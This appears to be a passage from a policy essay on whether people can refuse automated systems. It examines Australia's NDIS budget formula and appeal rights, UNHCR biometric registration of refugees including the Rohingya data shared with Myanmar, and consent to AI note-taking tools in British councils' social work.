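The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) says the tribunal's legal role will not change, because it will still have the same powers as the delegate. That is correct but not very reassuring for participants, because the delegate will have lost the power they most want the tribunal to use. Agency executives told a Senate hearing that most participants would no longer be able to appeal externally against their total funding (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). The tribunal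 will still be able to correct a calculation that breaks the rules and examine how the agency lets a participant use the money.

A participant who wins another assessment risks a lower result. The NDIA will carry out the new assessment as well. A senior manager told staff that, according to the agency's legal advice, the tribunal could not assign it to anyone outside the agency.

Participants could lose a way to get a badly wrong budget changed by a tribunal outside the agency. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency, 76% more than the year before, and the decision changed in 73% of cases. Fewer than 1% of participants appealed, and they probably had stronger grounds than most, so the 73% can't be taken as the share of all budgets that are wrong.

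### What happens to someone who won't take part

At the briefing, a staff member asked about participants who don't want to deal with the NDIA, including people who distrust the government because of their mental health. The manager replied that specialised teams would probably work with hospitals and prisons, and that the agency would have to find ways to make anxious people feel safe enough for an assessment. A gentler assessment would help many of them, but not a person who is calm, understands the process and still refuses.

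The August paper does not describe another route to a new budget. Participants can bring a relative or advocate, and they keep their current plan until the agency approves the new one. In the first consultation, some people asked to be assessed by someone they already knew. The department said this was not typical of other publicly funded systems.

A recorded refusal can also harm the person later. *Ability to Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making*, which deals with mental health data, argues that people must be able to opt out, and warns that an organisation may record those who do as non-compliant and use that record against them. In disability support, a note that someone "failed to engage" could make them look uncooperative at their next review, or suggest that they need little help. An agency could reduce this risk by recording what the person objected to, such as the formula or a particular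 assessor, and by barring staff from treating the objection as evidence about the person's needs.

### The positions in late 2026

The government says the new method will produce fairer and more consistent budgets, give participants more freedom in how they spend them, and reduce disputes. It cites a 2023 independent review of the scheme, which recommended a new assessment of support needs. Participants will also be able to have plans of up to five years, which means fewer assessments.

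Disability organisations mostly accept that the current system needs improvement, but they dispute the government's approach over secrecy and control. In December 2025, twelve Disability Representative Organisations jointly asked the NDIA to disclose where it would use automation, publish its legal advice on appeals and make sure participants could meaningfully challenge a budget. They warned that software built around average cases fails people with unusual or fluctuating needs. Guardian Australia reported that other advocates called the plan "robo-planning" and said it put lives at risk.

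The two sides also disagree about testing. The August paper describes the assessment as "independently validated". In March, Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, had told the government that nobody had yet validated the proposed tool with autistic people. In September, Weisenberger (2026) wrote in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that the algorithm still had not been validated and lacked approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices.

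Part of this disagreement may come from using one word for different things. The scheme will use a modified version of I-CAN, so evidence about the original may not apply. Even a well-tested assessment would not prove that the budget is right, because the rules that turn answers into dollars need their own test. The NDIA is now running mock assessments with participants to see whether the amounts fit their needs. Until those results are public, participants have little evidence for deciding whether to trust the system.

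### Testing the case for formulas

Formulas have an advantage over unaided judgement because they always give the same budget for the same answers, which no group of human planners can guarantee. The Australian Psychological Society's *‘Overwhelming sense of doom’* reports that advocates sometimes see dramatically different plans for people with very similar disabilities and circumstances.

But the answers come from people. In the invented formula at the start of this section, a one-point difference between two assessors cost a man $6,000. A fixed formula removes the planner's discretion but not the assessor's, so nobody later in the process can make up for a bad score. *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, from the University of New South Wales, accepts that human planners can be biased but argues that removing their discretion makes it more serious if the assessment misses something. A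 formula can also be consistently wrong, as in Arkansas, where coding errors affected everyone with the same condition.

The argument about equal treatment is strongest for people who can't afford medical reports. NDIA managers said the new method would spare participants the cost of collecting them. The August paper only partly supports this, because most of the 23 specialised assessments still depend on a report from a health professional. People with complicated needs will therefore still need these reports, and those who can pay for them may keep some of their advantage. Equal treatment also requires the agency to notice relevant differences. Two people with the same score may need different support if one has good and bad days and the assessor visited on a good one.

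Cost is a legitimate concern in a taxpayer-funded scheme. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) says rapidly rising costs threaten the scheme's future. A formula makes spending easier to predict. It also makes cuts easier, because changing one price or default amount can reduce thousands of budgets without anyone looking at each person's needs. The government can also cut budgets without a formula. NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced that some budgets would fall over the following 12 months, well before the new method starts. If the government wants to spend less on each person, it should say so and defend the decision rather than leave people to infer it from their scores.

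These arguments justify a common standard for everyone, but they don't show that software has to apply it in every case. A participant who objects could ask a trained planner to set her budget using the same prices and the same definition of need. As with an alternative to Allegheny County's housing score, she would have to accept the result even if it was lower. Planners would cost more than software, and their figures would vary. The NDIA could measure that variation by having several planners set a budget for each person in its mock assessments without seeing the calculated amounts. Large differences between planners would support the agency's case. If the planners' figures were close to each other but far from the formula's, the error would more likely be in the formula.

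### Consent from someone with an intellectual disability

An agency that offered such a choice would have to offer it to people who find the decision hard to understand. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means they can hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. Legal capacity does not depend on a person's mental capacity to make a particular decision. The article requires governments to give people the support they may need to use their legal capacity.

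Supported decision-making puts this into practice. Suppose the NDIA wants to assess a woman with an intellectual disability who lives in a group home. She chooses someone she trusts to help her. The agency sends them an explanation in short sentences and pictures, and the helper goes through it with her over several days. Before the meeting, the assessor asks her to say in her own words what it is for and what could happen to her support. If she says it is a health check, they explain it again. Once she understands, the decision is hers, even if her helper thinks it unwise.

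To consent, she needs to know that a computer will work out her budget from her answers, that the amount may go down, whether a person can change it, and what happens if she says no. She doesn't need to follow the arithmetic. Few people, disabled or not, could judge a set of regression weights, and agencies don't treat people without disabilities as unable to consent for that reason.

Under substituted decision-making, a guardian or other representative decides for her, traditionally according to what they think is in her best interests. The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that governments should replace such arrangements with support. When nobody can establish what a person wants, despite real effort, the committee asks for the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Her sister might know, for example, that questions from strangers about washing have always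 distressed her. Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that it still allows substituted decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it does not bind Idaho or Arkansas. Idaho's duty to provide a suitable representative serves a related purpose, however.

Critics of the committee's position point out that some people can't communicate any preference about a budget, and that calling somebody else's guess "support" may hide who decided. This is a serious worry in disability services because many potential helpers have an interest in the outcome. The group home's manager may depend on income from the woman's budget. Her mother may want more paid help, or may be too proud to admit needing it, and the assessor works for the agency that pays. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. An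 agency seeking consent should therefore let the woman choose a helper from outside the services she pays for, fund an independent advocate if she has nobody, and record who helped her and how.

Even excellent support doesn't make a compulsory assessment voluntary. If the woman will lose her care by refusing, the agency should tell her so and not ask her to sign a consent form. It can still let her choose who accompanies her, where they meet and when they take breaks, and give her time to correct the report before the software calculates her budget. People responding to Australia's first consultation asked for supported decision-making, meetings spread over several sessions and a chance to review the report before the agency sets the budget. The August paper meets some of these requests by allowing a support person and having the assessor check the information with the participant at the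 end of the discussion.

She may also need help long after the assessment. Since August 2026, only a participant, a formally appointed plan nominee or a child's representative has been able to ask for a full reassessment before the scheduled date, according to NDIS (2026). This protects participants from requests made without their knowledge. But a friend who notices that the woman has stopped washing because her hours have run out can't make the request for her. The friend has to help her understand that she can ask, and then help her make the request.

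## Refugee aid: biometric registration as a condition of help

Many refugees arrive without papers, and an agency that hands out food or cash needs to know whom it has already helped. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, now often relies on biometric matching for this. The software checks whether someone is the person on the list, and she may get nothing until it finds a match. Unlike the budget formulas in disability support, it does not work out how much help she needs. According to UNHCR's *Biometrics* (2022), a leaflet for refugees in Jordan, 79 UNHCR operations process biometric data.

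### How a scan becomes a yes or a no

In Bangladesh, UNHCR and the government jointly register Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. According to UNHCR's *Privacy Notice*, staff photograph each person, take all ten fingerprints and scan both irises, although some recent arrivals go through a procedure without the iris scan.

Iris software converts the pattern in the coloured part of the eye into a long string of ones and zeros. When the person comes back, the software makes a new string and counts the positions where it differs from the stored one:

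Difference = positions that differ / positions compared

Two scans of the same eye never agree completely. Scans of different eyes disagree at about half the positions, as two series of coin tosses would. Suppose a system compares 2,000 positions and accepts a scan if no more than 32% of them differ. A woman's new scan differs from her registered one at 300 positions (15%), so the system recognises her. A month later, her eye is watering and the sun is shining on the camera. This time 700 positions (35%) differ, and the system rejects her.

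The agency could accept larger differences, but the system would then mistake one person for another more often. This risk grows with the number of people enrolled, because a machine that asks for no card or number has to search through all of them. If each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, the chance of at least one among N people is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the chance of falsely matching two different people is one in ten million and the database holds a million people, each new person checked against it has about a 10% chance of a false match. A large database therefore needs a strict matching threshold, which also means rejecting more people who are telling the truth about who they are.

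A rejected refugee can try again, but a false match can make a new applicant look like someone claiming aid twice. In an iris scheme for Afghan refugees, UNHCR protected privacy by removing the link between iris codes and personal details. Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016) explains that officials then could not tell whether a match was false or the refugee was lying.

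### An iris payment in Jordan

Suppose a Sudanese woman who lives alone in Amman qualifies for monthly cash. UNHCR scanned her irises when she registered, and a worker later visited her home to assess her need. Under the process described in UNHCR's *Cash Assistance Dashboard* (2018), she gets a text message when the money is available. She goes to a Cairo Amman Bank cash machine and looks into its camera. Software checks the scan against UNHCR's database and confirms her identity to the bank. The machine then pays out 80 dinars (about $113). She needs no card or PIN, and UNHCR says the bank never receives her biometric data.

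Syrians in Azraq camp have also paid for groceries by iris scan. In Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*, Sameera Sabbouh complains that the scanner needs two or three tries to recognize her eye. Another resident, Mohammad Jabbar al-Helak, finds it much better than a card he could lose and a PIN he could forget.

UNHCR's *Basic Needs Cash Assistance Jordan Programme Assessment 2025* (2026) compares the payment methods, using interviews with 1,658 recipients:

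| Payment method | Share of recipients | Had technical trouble | Needed help | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile wallet | 70% | 2% | 17% | 93% |
| Iris scan at a cash machine | 18% | 24% | 25% | 96% |
| Bank card | 11% | 8% | 67% | 96% |

Nearly all the iris users who had technical trouble said the problem was the scan itself. A failed scan can mean another journey, and waiting is hard for most recipients, since 98% cannot fully cover their basic needs. Cards fail less often, but two-thirds of their users need help. Many of these users are old and have trouble getting around or using the card.

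UNHCR tells refugees in Jordan that biometrics are not mandatory for receiving cash. The alternatives in its leaflet are for people with medical conditions that affect the scan. They can provide medical records and get a card, or have a relative on the same file collect the money. The woman in Amman has healthy eyes and lives alone, so neither option helps her. If she objects to the scan, she must show a legitimate ground related to her personal situation, and senior staff will decide. UNHCR promises that refusing won't affect her status, and a spokesman told Context that refugees who opted out would still get the same level of help. But the leaflet doesn't describe how she would collect the money.

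People who use the mobile wallet may also need an iris scan. In 2022 they had to look into an iris camera every month before the money reached their phones. If UNHCR still requires this, most recipients depend on iris matching even though few use the cash machines.

Refugees who dislike the system may also keep quiet about it. In the camps, 31% told UNHCR's interviewers that they would not be at all comfortable making a complaint. Only 17% of camp residents with a complaint or other feedback had submitted it.

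### The Rohingya strike over identity cards

Myanmar denies citizenship to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from the west of the country. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh after the Myanmar army attacked them in August 2017. In June 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees and giving them an identity card, the Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

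In November 2018 refugees in several camps went on strike over the cards. Shops closed, and Rohingya teachers, builders and health workers stayed at home. Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps* reports that they wanted the card to call them Rohingya instead of "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals". They also asked agencies to stop collecting biometric and family data because they feared that Myanmar would obtain it and use it to label them as militants or foreigners. In a statement that Reuters quoted in The Financial Express' *Bangladesh faces refugee anger over term 'Rohingya', data collection* (2018), they said the name mattered because "we have been persecuted because of our identity".

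According to Asia Times, leaders called off the strike on its first day because officials had agreed to talk. Its report that the cards now listed the refugees' ethnicity appears to be wrong. Global Voices' *For Rohingya refugees, ID systems have brought coercion, violence and denial* (2020) found their ethnicity listed only in the database behind the cards, and in 2025 UNHCR confirmed that its new cards would also leave it out.

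Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault* quotes refugee camp leaders who said that Bangladeshi officers hit and threatened them on 1 November 2018 to make them tell residents of their blocks to accept the cards. Several women in another camp also reported beatings, which a senior Bangladeshi official denied. Officials told The Daily Star that nobody had been forced.

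Taslima, a refugee whose family received their cards in July 2019, told Global Voices that they "had no choice" because officials had threatened to withhold their rations and make them leave the camp.

### Names sent to Myanmar

The strikers were right to worry about Myanmar. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data on each person, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar approved about 42,000 people. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 their data, including thumbprint images, came from the joint registration.

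Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had thought registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. One of them noticed on his way home that his receipt had a box about sharing his data with Myanmar, and that somebody had ticked "yes" without asking him. The receipt was only in English, which three of the 24 could read.

Only one of the 24 refugees recalled a question about Myanmar. He agreed because he needed the card and did not think he could get it if he said no. Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and they went into hiding in other camps. By the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any refugees in the camps to return.

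UNHCR denied wrongdoing. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), it says staff asked refugees whether aid organisations in Bangladesh could have their data, and then asked separately whether Bangladesh could share it with Myanmar. According to UNHCR, staff explained this in the refugees' own languages, confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking a signature, and made clear that anyone who refused would get the same help.

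The interviews cannot show how often staff skipped the second question, because only 24 people were interviewed and most of them were on the lists. But the English receipt is hard to reconcile with careful explanation. UNHCR also acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases. It said the vast majority of refugees had agreed, but did not say how many had refused. If only a handful refused to share their data with the government they had fled, that would suggest most did not understand the question or did not feel free to refuse.

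Later research supports the refugees' account. Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism*, drew on seven focus groups and interviews with 12 refugees. Many participants had never heard the English words "informed consent", but they recognised the idea as *ejajot*, a Rohingya word for permission given willingly to someone you trust. They remembered community leaders explaining the registration, but none felt that anyone had obtained their *ejajot*.

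Hossain and colleagues also wonder whether Human Rights Watch's standard was too strict. They point out that agencies had to register hundreds of thousands of traumatised people quickly, and that the refugees they met valued *ejajot* but did not seem to consider its absence a pressing concern. This is a reasonable defence of the first registration in 2017, but a much weaker one of the question about Myanmar, which was not urgent. UNHCR could have issued the cards first and asked that question months later, in a separate interview that did not affect anyone's food aid. Human Rights Watch recommended keeping the card and the question separate.

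### Families who lost their food for refusing

In 2018 refugees could, at least officially, refuse to let Myanmar see their data and still get a card. Refusing biometric registration itself has had much harsher consequences. In May 2023 UNHCR announced that refugees in two older camps, Nayapara and Kutupalong, had to update their biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. Everyone aged five or over had to take part. Many families in these camps had fled Myanmar in the early 1990s.

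The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that between 300 and 400 Rohingya families refused biometric registration and lost their food and cooking fuel. They worried that their data could reach the authorities in Bangladesh or Myanmar, and said they had never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. In March 2025 they held a sit-in, and UNHCR confirmed in a letter that unregistered people could not receive humanitarian aid. The families later complained to four UN human rights experts.

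UNHCR says it explained the exercise, offered counselling and reviewed the objections, but found no specific risk that justified treating these families differently. It says they can still use clinics and schools, and can register at any time. Refugee representatives dispute this. One told The Diplomat that clinics had turned away people who showed their old documents. Children lost their rations because of their parents' decision, and another representative asked how they were supposed to study while hungry.

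It is reasonable for UNHCR to check who is collecting food, but hunger is too severe a penalty for declining one method of proving who you are. UNHCR could instead have compared the families' faces with photographs in its old files and asked neighbours who had known them for decades. These checks would be hard to do for the 1.13 million Rohingya enrolled in the system, but they are manageable for about 400 families. More people might then refuse, and UNHCR would need a limit or a stricter check in person.

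### Fraud, speed and the dispute in Yemen

UNHCR defends biometrics mainly as a protection against fraud, which matters more when donors are cutting their funding. When it began giving cash to Iraqi refugees in Jordan in 2008, it used bank cards. UNHCR reports that people often lost their cards or forgot their PINs, and sometimes gave the card to another family when they moved. In Biometric Update's *UN using IrisGuard iris recognition devices to aid Syrian refugees*, Andrew Harper, then UNHCR's representative in Jordan, described people going back to Syria and selling their PINs. He credited iris scans with reducing fraud.

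These problems are plausible, and a scan does make it harder to sell or lend an entitlement. But a fall in the number of people collecting aid is ambiguous evidence of fraud, because a scanner can deter eligible people as well as cheats. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are false, and the scan stops them all but also fails to recognise 3% of the 9,800 honest claimants. It then turns away 294 eligible people. If the agency gives those people a card, it gives aid to everyone who is eligible and keeps nearly all of the protection against fraud.

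The evidence on speed is mixed. Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* credits UNHCR's work in Iraq with cutting the time to open a payment account from more than two months to under three seconds. At the launch of Jordan's iris network, Saudi Gazette's *Cash aid for Jordan’s refugees an iris scan away* reported that refugees would get their cash in less than 30 seconds. But UNHCR's *Post Distribution Monitoring Report 2021* (2021) found that the share of recipients in Jordan who had difficulty withdrawing their money rose from 20% in October 2020 to 25% in August 2021. The most common problem was having to scan their eye several times.

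In Yemen, a dispute over biometrics cut off food aid for many people. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, wanted to register recipients biometrically after finding that food meant for hungry people was going to others. The Houthi movement, which controlled the capital, Sanaa, objected to the agency controlling the data. In June 2019 WFP suspended part of its aid there, affecting about 850,000 people, but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. The two sides reached an agreement that August.

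WFP stopped food aid in Sanaa when the Houthis refused biometric registration, though the people who lost the food had not refused it themselves. WFP had a serious reason, since continuing would have supported a system that robbed the same people. But biometrics could have solved only part of the problem. A fingerprint check can expose invented recipients and people collecting twice, but it can't prevent theft from a warehouse.

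In Biometric Update's *Fraud accusations at UN refugee agency highlight importance of biometric systems*, UNHCR explains that security conditions in Yemen and Libya prevent it from using biometrics, so it takes other measures against fraud. Those may work less well, but UNHCR's work in Yemen shows that it can deliver aid without scanning everyone.

### The Red Cross card

The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy in 2019 that gives people more control over their biometrics. When it uses fingerprints to check who is collecting aid, it can store a person's fingerprint only on a card that she keeps. A scanner compares her finger with the card at each distribution, and she can return or destroy the card if she changes her mind. Because the organisation has no copy, it cannot hand over the fingerprints if a government demands those of everyone who received food.

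This would have protected the Rohingya from much of what they feared, because Bangladesh would have had no central set of fingerprints to pass on. It also avoids false matches in a large database, since the fingerprint reader compares each person with only one stored print.

The card can show that the woman collecting the food is the woman who registered, but not that she registered only once. To find out whether she holds a second card under another name, an agency has to compare her fingerprint with everyone else's. Agencies that worry mostly about stolen or borrowed cards could therefore adopt the Red Cross design and lose little, but those more worried about double registration would need another check, such as home visits. Refugees who don't want to give a fingerprint at all still need another way to get aid.

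### From consent to mandate

UNHCR used to put more weight on consent. Its 2015 data protection policy lists consent first among four grounds for using refugees' data, and defines it as freely given and informed. But UNHCR's 2018 *Data Protection Guidance* recognises that consent may not be freely given when people depend on the agency for food or cash, because they "may see no alternative to agreeing". It therefore allows staff to rely instead on UNHCR's mandate, the task the UN has given it, when registration is a precondition for protection and aid.

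UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) lists consent as one of six grounds for processing personal data. UNHCR's current notice for refugees in Bangladesh bases registration on the agency's mandate, public order and security, and a 2025 Bangladeshi data protection ordinance. The notice does not mention consent as a ground.

UNHCR avoids asking hungry people for consent that they can't freely give when it relies on its mandate instead. According to the UNHCR guidance, staff must then take more responsibility for weighing the risks, and must still tell people what will happen to their data. But a refugee can only object to the use of her data, and UNHCR decides whether her reasons are good enough. If it relied on consent, her refusal would mean that it should not use the data.

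What a refusal costs now depends on the country and on what the person refuses:

| Place and period | What the refugee refuses | Consequence, according to UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2022 | Biometric enrolment | No effect on status |
| Bangladesh, 2018 | Sharing data with Myanmar | Same card and same aid |
| Bangladesh, 2023 to 2025 | Updating biometrics | No food distributions; clinics and schools stay open |
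| Bangladesh, 2026 | Data processing that the joint system requires | Possible deregistration and loss of protection and aid |

The last row comes from UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, which explains a change due in 2026. Bangladeshi authorities will get access to refugees' data, including photographs and fingerprints, through a new government database. These authorities include the foreign ministry, the passport department, the telecoms regulator and the Election Commission. UNHCR says they will see no new categories of data, and that Bangladesh has promised not to share any of the data with Myanmar. One benefit for refugees is that the government plans to let them buy SIM cards legally.

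UNHCR tells refugees that they don't need to do anything for the change to cover them. So a woman who gave her fingerprints in 2018 to get food may find them in a database that is also used to keep refugees off the voter rolls. Bangladesh is entitled to protect its elections, but that is a different purpose from feeding her. UNHCR could at least ask refugees for consent again before giving more authorities access to their fingerprints, and let those who refuse keep their rations.

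### Faces, chatbots and automated decisions

Facial recognition makes this kind of reuse easier. Iris and fingerprint scans require the refugee to be present, but software can make a face template from an existing photograph. The update that the families in Nayapara and Kutupalong refused included face biometrics as well as irises and fingerprints. Someone who agrees to a photograph on an identity card has not thereby agreed to be recognised by a camera at a food distribution, so an agency that adds facial recognition should ask separately and keep checking cards by eye for people who refuse.

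Chatbots are easier to avoid than biometric registration. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has tested an AI assistant in Signpost, its online information service for displaced people. The assistant drafted answers for staff to check. The checks protect people from some wrong answers, but people may not realise that software helped to write the reply or processed what they disclosed about their asylum claim. The service should tell them before they type, and offer a person who answers without the assistant. If UNHCR introduced a chatbot for the Rohingya, the free helpline and information desks it already runs for them could serve as the human alternative.

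Under its 2022 policy, UNHCR may not let software alone make decisions that seriously harm a person's interests, unless the person consents, a contract requires it, or UN rules explicitly authorise it. Those rules include UNHCR's own policies, so the agency can create its own exceptions. A cash machine's rejection of a refugee's iris scan at night, with no staff to help, comes close to the kind of decision the policy describes.

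The rule would not have helped the families in Nayapara and Kutupalong, however, because software did not decide alone. UNHCR staff reviewed their objections but still required the scan, without offering a human alternative.

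## AI note-taking in British social work: a refusal offered at each meeting

Many British councils now let social workers record meetings with an AI transcription tool, and many promise clients that they can refuse each time. If a client refuses, the social worker can take notes by hand, whereas the UNHCR staff insisted on an iris scan. The choice matters because a council uses the notes to decide what care someone gets, and a court may read them before it decides where a child will live.

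### From the living room to the case file

One widely used tool is Magic Notes, which its maker, the London company Beam, also calls Beam Notes. Suppose a social worker from Camden, in north London, visits a man of 79 to find out what help he needs at home. Camden Council's *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), a study of the privacy risks of its trial, sets out the steps:

1. The worker tells him about the tool. If he doesn't object, she taps a button on her work phone and they talk.
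2. The phone sends the audio to servers in Britain that Beam rents from Amazon.
3. Whisper, a speech recognition program, turns the audio into a transcript.
4. A language model from OpenAI drafts a summary, following instructions that Beam and Camden have agreed for that type of meeting. It may also suggest actions.
5. The worker checks the draft, corrects it and copies it into the council's case management system.
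6. Beam deletes its data within a month.

In the fourth step, the tool does more than record. During a role play for Camden staff, the person playing the client mentioned in passing that they struggled slightly to use their phone. Neither participant picked up on it, but the tool's summary included a suggestion to look into technology training. The suggestion was useful, and it was also a small judgement about the client's needs that nobody in the room had made.

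Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist in one. But it also leaves out some of what people say, depending on the template. Morgan explained in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for people who work with children, that the template for general meetings keeps remarks about football and the weather, while the one for formal supervision drops them.

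Other councils keep the recordings longer, up to 90 days in Dumfries and Galloway. Deletion by Beam may not remove every copy, because under Camden's assessment the worker downloads the audio to the council's own network.

### What social workers gain, and what goes wrong

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of AI note-taking tools, in February 2026. It drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. In an article with the same title, Parker (2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Morgan guessed that at least 25 of Scotland's 32 councils had such a tool.

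Social workers have good reasons to like AI note-taking tools. They spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with clients, according to Parker. Morgan's council found that its children's social workers were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for. Some of the institute's interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. A few were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop.

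They also found errors. One draft described a client's suicidal thoughts, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned any. The worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's records. Other drafts contained wrong names, or focused on a family's pets when the real subject was the parents' arguments, which were distressing their child. One worker described the tool's language about children in her care as "horrific". The tools can also be less accurate for people who have regional accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English, so they are more likely to misreport these clients.

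The record's accuracy then depends on the worker's check. Some interviewees spent two minutes on it, while others spent hours and lost any time the tool had saved. None reported filing an error themselves, but some believed they had seen errors in colleagues' records, so some probably do get through. Handwritten notes contain mistakes too, and Parker accepts that a well-used tool may match or beat the notes of an overstretched worker. Councils have little evidence either way. Essex County Council's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) mention a 4% inaccuracy in its trial but do not define it, so the figure could refer to misspelled names or to invented symptoms, which would be far more serious.

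The institute learned about clients mainly from the professionals who work with them. In a summary of the study, CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for people who need social care, says that councils' own evaluations overwhelmingly measured efficiency and that almost no systematic evidence exists on how the tools affect people's experience of care.

An experiment by researchers at the University of York and elsewhere comes closer to the client's view. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, identified four groups: enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant. According to slides that CELCIS published, the researchers gave each of 1,127 carers one of three versions of a story about a social worker assessing the needs of a person called Alex. The worker took notes by hand, used Magic Notes and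 checked the summary, or used Magic Notes without checking the summary. Carers strongly disliked the unchecked version. They rated the checked version above handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating Alex as a person.

Most of the carers who commented were cautious adopters, who wanted a human check and a clear chance to consent. But they were commenting on an invented meeting, so no social worker was waiting for their answer.

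### What the leaflets promise

Beam supplies councils with a template leaflet for clients, in which it compares its tool, Magic Notes, to a professional minute taker and says "there is no obligation for us to use this tool". Conwy County Borough Council's *What is Magic Notes?* tells clients in north Wales that they can refuse it "even mid-way through a recording". Bristol City Council's *Assessment recording summary* promises that "Saying no will not affect your care or support". Sandwell Council's easy-read version, *Magic Notes*, tells clients, "If you don't want Magic Notes to be used, that is fine."

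These are clear offers of a human alternative, which few clients in the earlier cases received. The leaflets are weaker on the information a person needs to choose. Beam's template describes the tool as transcribing "accurately and unbiasedly", without indicating that a draft could include something nobody said. Both the template and Conwy's leaflet mention AI only to promise that the client's data won't be used to train it, so a reader could easily conclude that the tool just types what people say.

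The right to stop midway is also smaller than it sounds. These are the rules in three councils:

| Council and service | At the start | After a refusal | After an objection midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Somerset, adults | Worker asks for explicit consent | Worker takes notes by hand | Recording stops; council may use the part it has |
| Lambeth, children | Worker asks for consent | Worker takes notes by hand | Recording stops; council will use the part it has |
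| Camden, adults | Worker tells the client, who can object | Worker can dictate notes into the tool later | Recording stops; council can use the part it has |

The rules come from North Somerset Council's *Covert/Overt Recording Guidance* (2025), Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice*, and two Camden Council pages, *Recording meetings* for staff and *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* for residents. Lambeth and Camden both explain that the meeting would otherwise have been "ineffective".

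That reason is weak. Suppose a mother agrees to the recording, starts to describe her partner's violence and then asks the worker to stop. The council still keeps the part she most wants off the recording. The worker has to document what she heard, particularly if a child is in danger, but she could write it from memory and delete the audio. Councils should at least warn clients in their leaflets that stopping the tool doesn't erase what they have already said.

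Camden's rule on dictation also limits the first kind of refusal. If the man of 79 refuses to be recorded, the worker can leave, dictate her notes to Magic Notes and have it write the summary. Some of the institute's interviewees did this in their cars. His voice isn't recorded, but details of his health and family still pass through the same AI system, and he may not know it. Essex's ethics committee saw a similar problem and asked the council to separate consent to the recording from consent to the summary.

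Magic Notes may later process even the handwritten notes, because it can also condense a client's existing records into a report. Croydon Council's *Privacy notices* give that function its own legal basis, separate from the consent that Croydon seeks for each recording.

### Saying no to the person who asks

It is usually the social worker who asks for permission, and she may be hoping to avoid typing in the evening. She will also write the assessment that determines what help the client gets. Both Morgan and the institute's interviewees said that few people objected. This may show that clients are comfortable, or that they don't want to annoy someone they depend on.

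In Dumfries and Galloway the refusals had come from parents and carers, not children, and Morgan thought children might be going along with the tool because of the imbalance of power. Some of the institute's interviewees in adult services said they would not use the tool with a person who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because it would distress that person. They also found it hard to have a meaningful conversation about consent in a crisis, or with someone who had trouble understanding what the tool was. In such cases the worker can leave the recorder off, which protects people who would struggle to refuse.

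Managers can make refusal harder, because a worker whose manager watches her consent rate has a reason to persuade hesitant clients to agree. The Essex minutes record that service managers are responsible for motivating social workers with low "usage or consent rates". The ethics committee asked what the council was doing to "combat" low participation, and wanted reassurance and encouragement for staff and for the adults who used the tool least. The stated aim was to give workers confidence, and a nervous explanation may well put clients off.

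An example from American health care shows how such persuasion can work. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser Permanente in California, says patients often hear that the recording tool reduces doctors' burnout and gives them more time with their families. Patients may then feel guilty about refusing. Her colleague Ligia Pacheco refused the tool at her own appointment. The doctor stopped recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors. Kaiser says it records no one without their knowledge and consent. A council client who senses the same discomfort may find it harder to change social workers.

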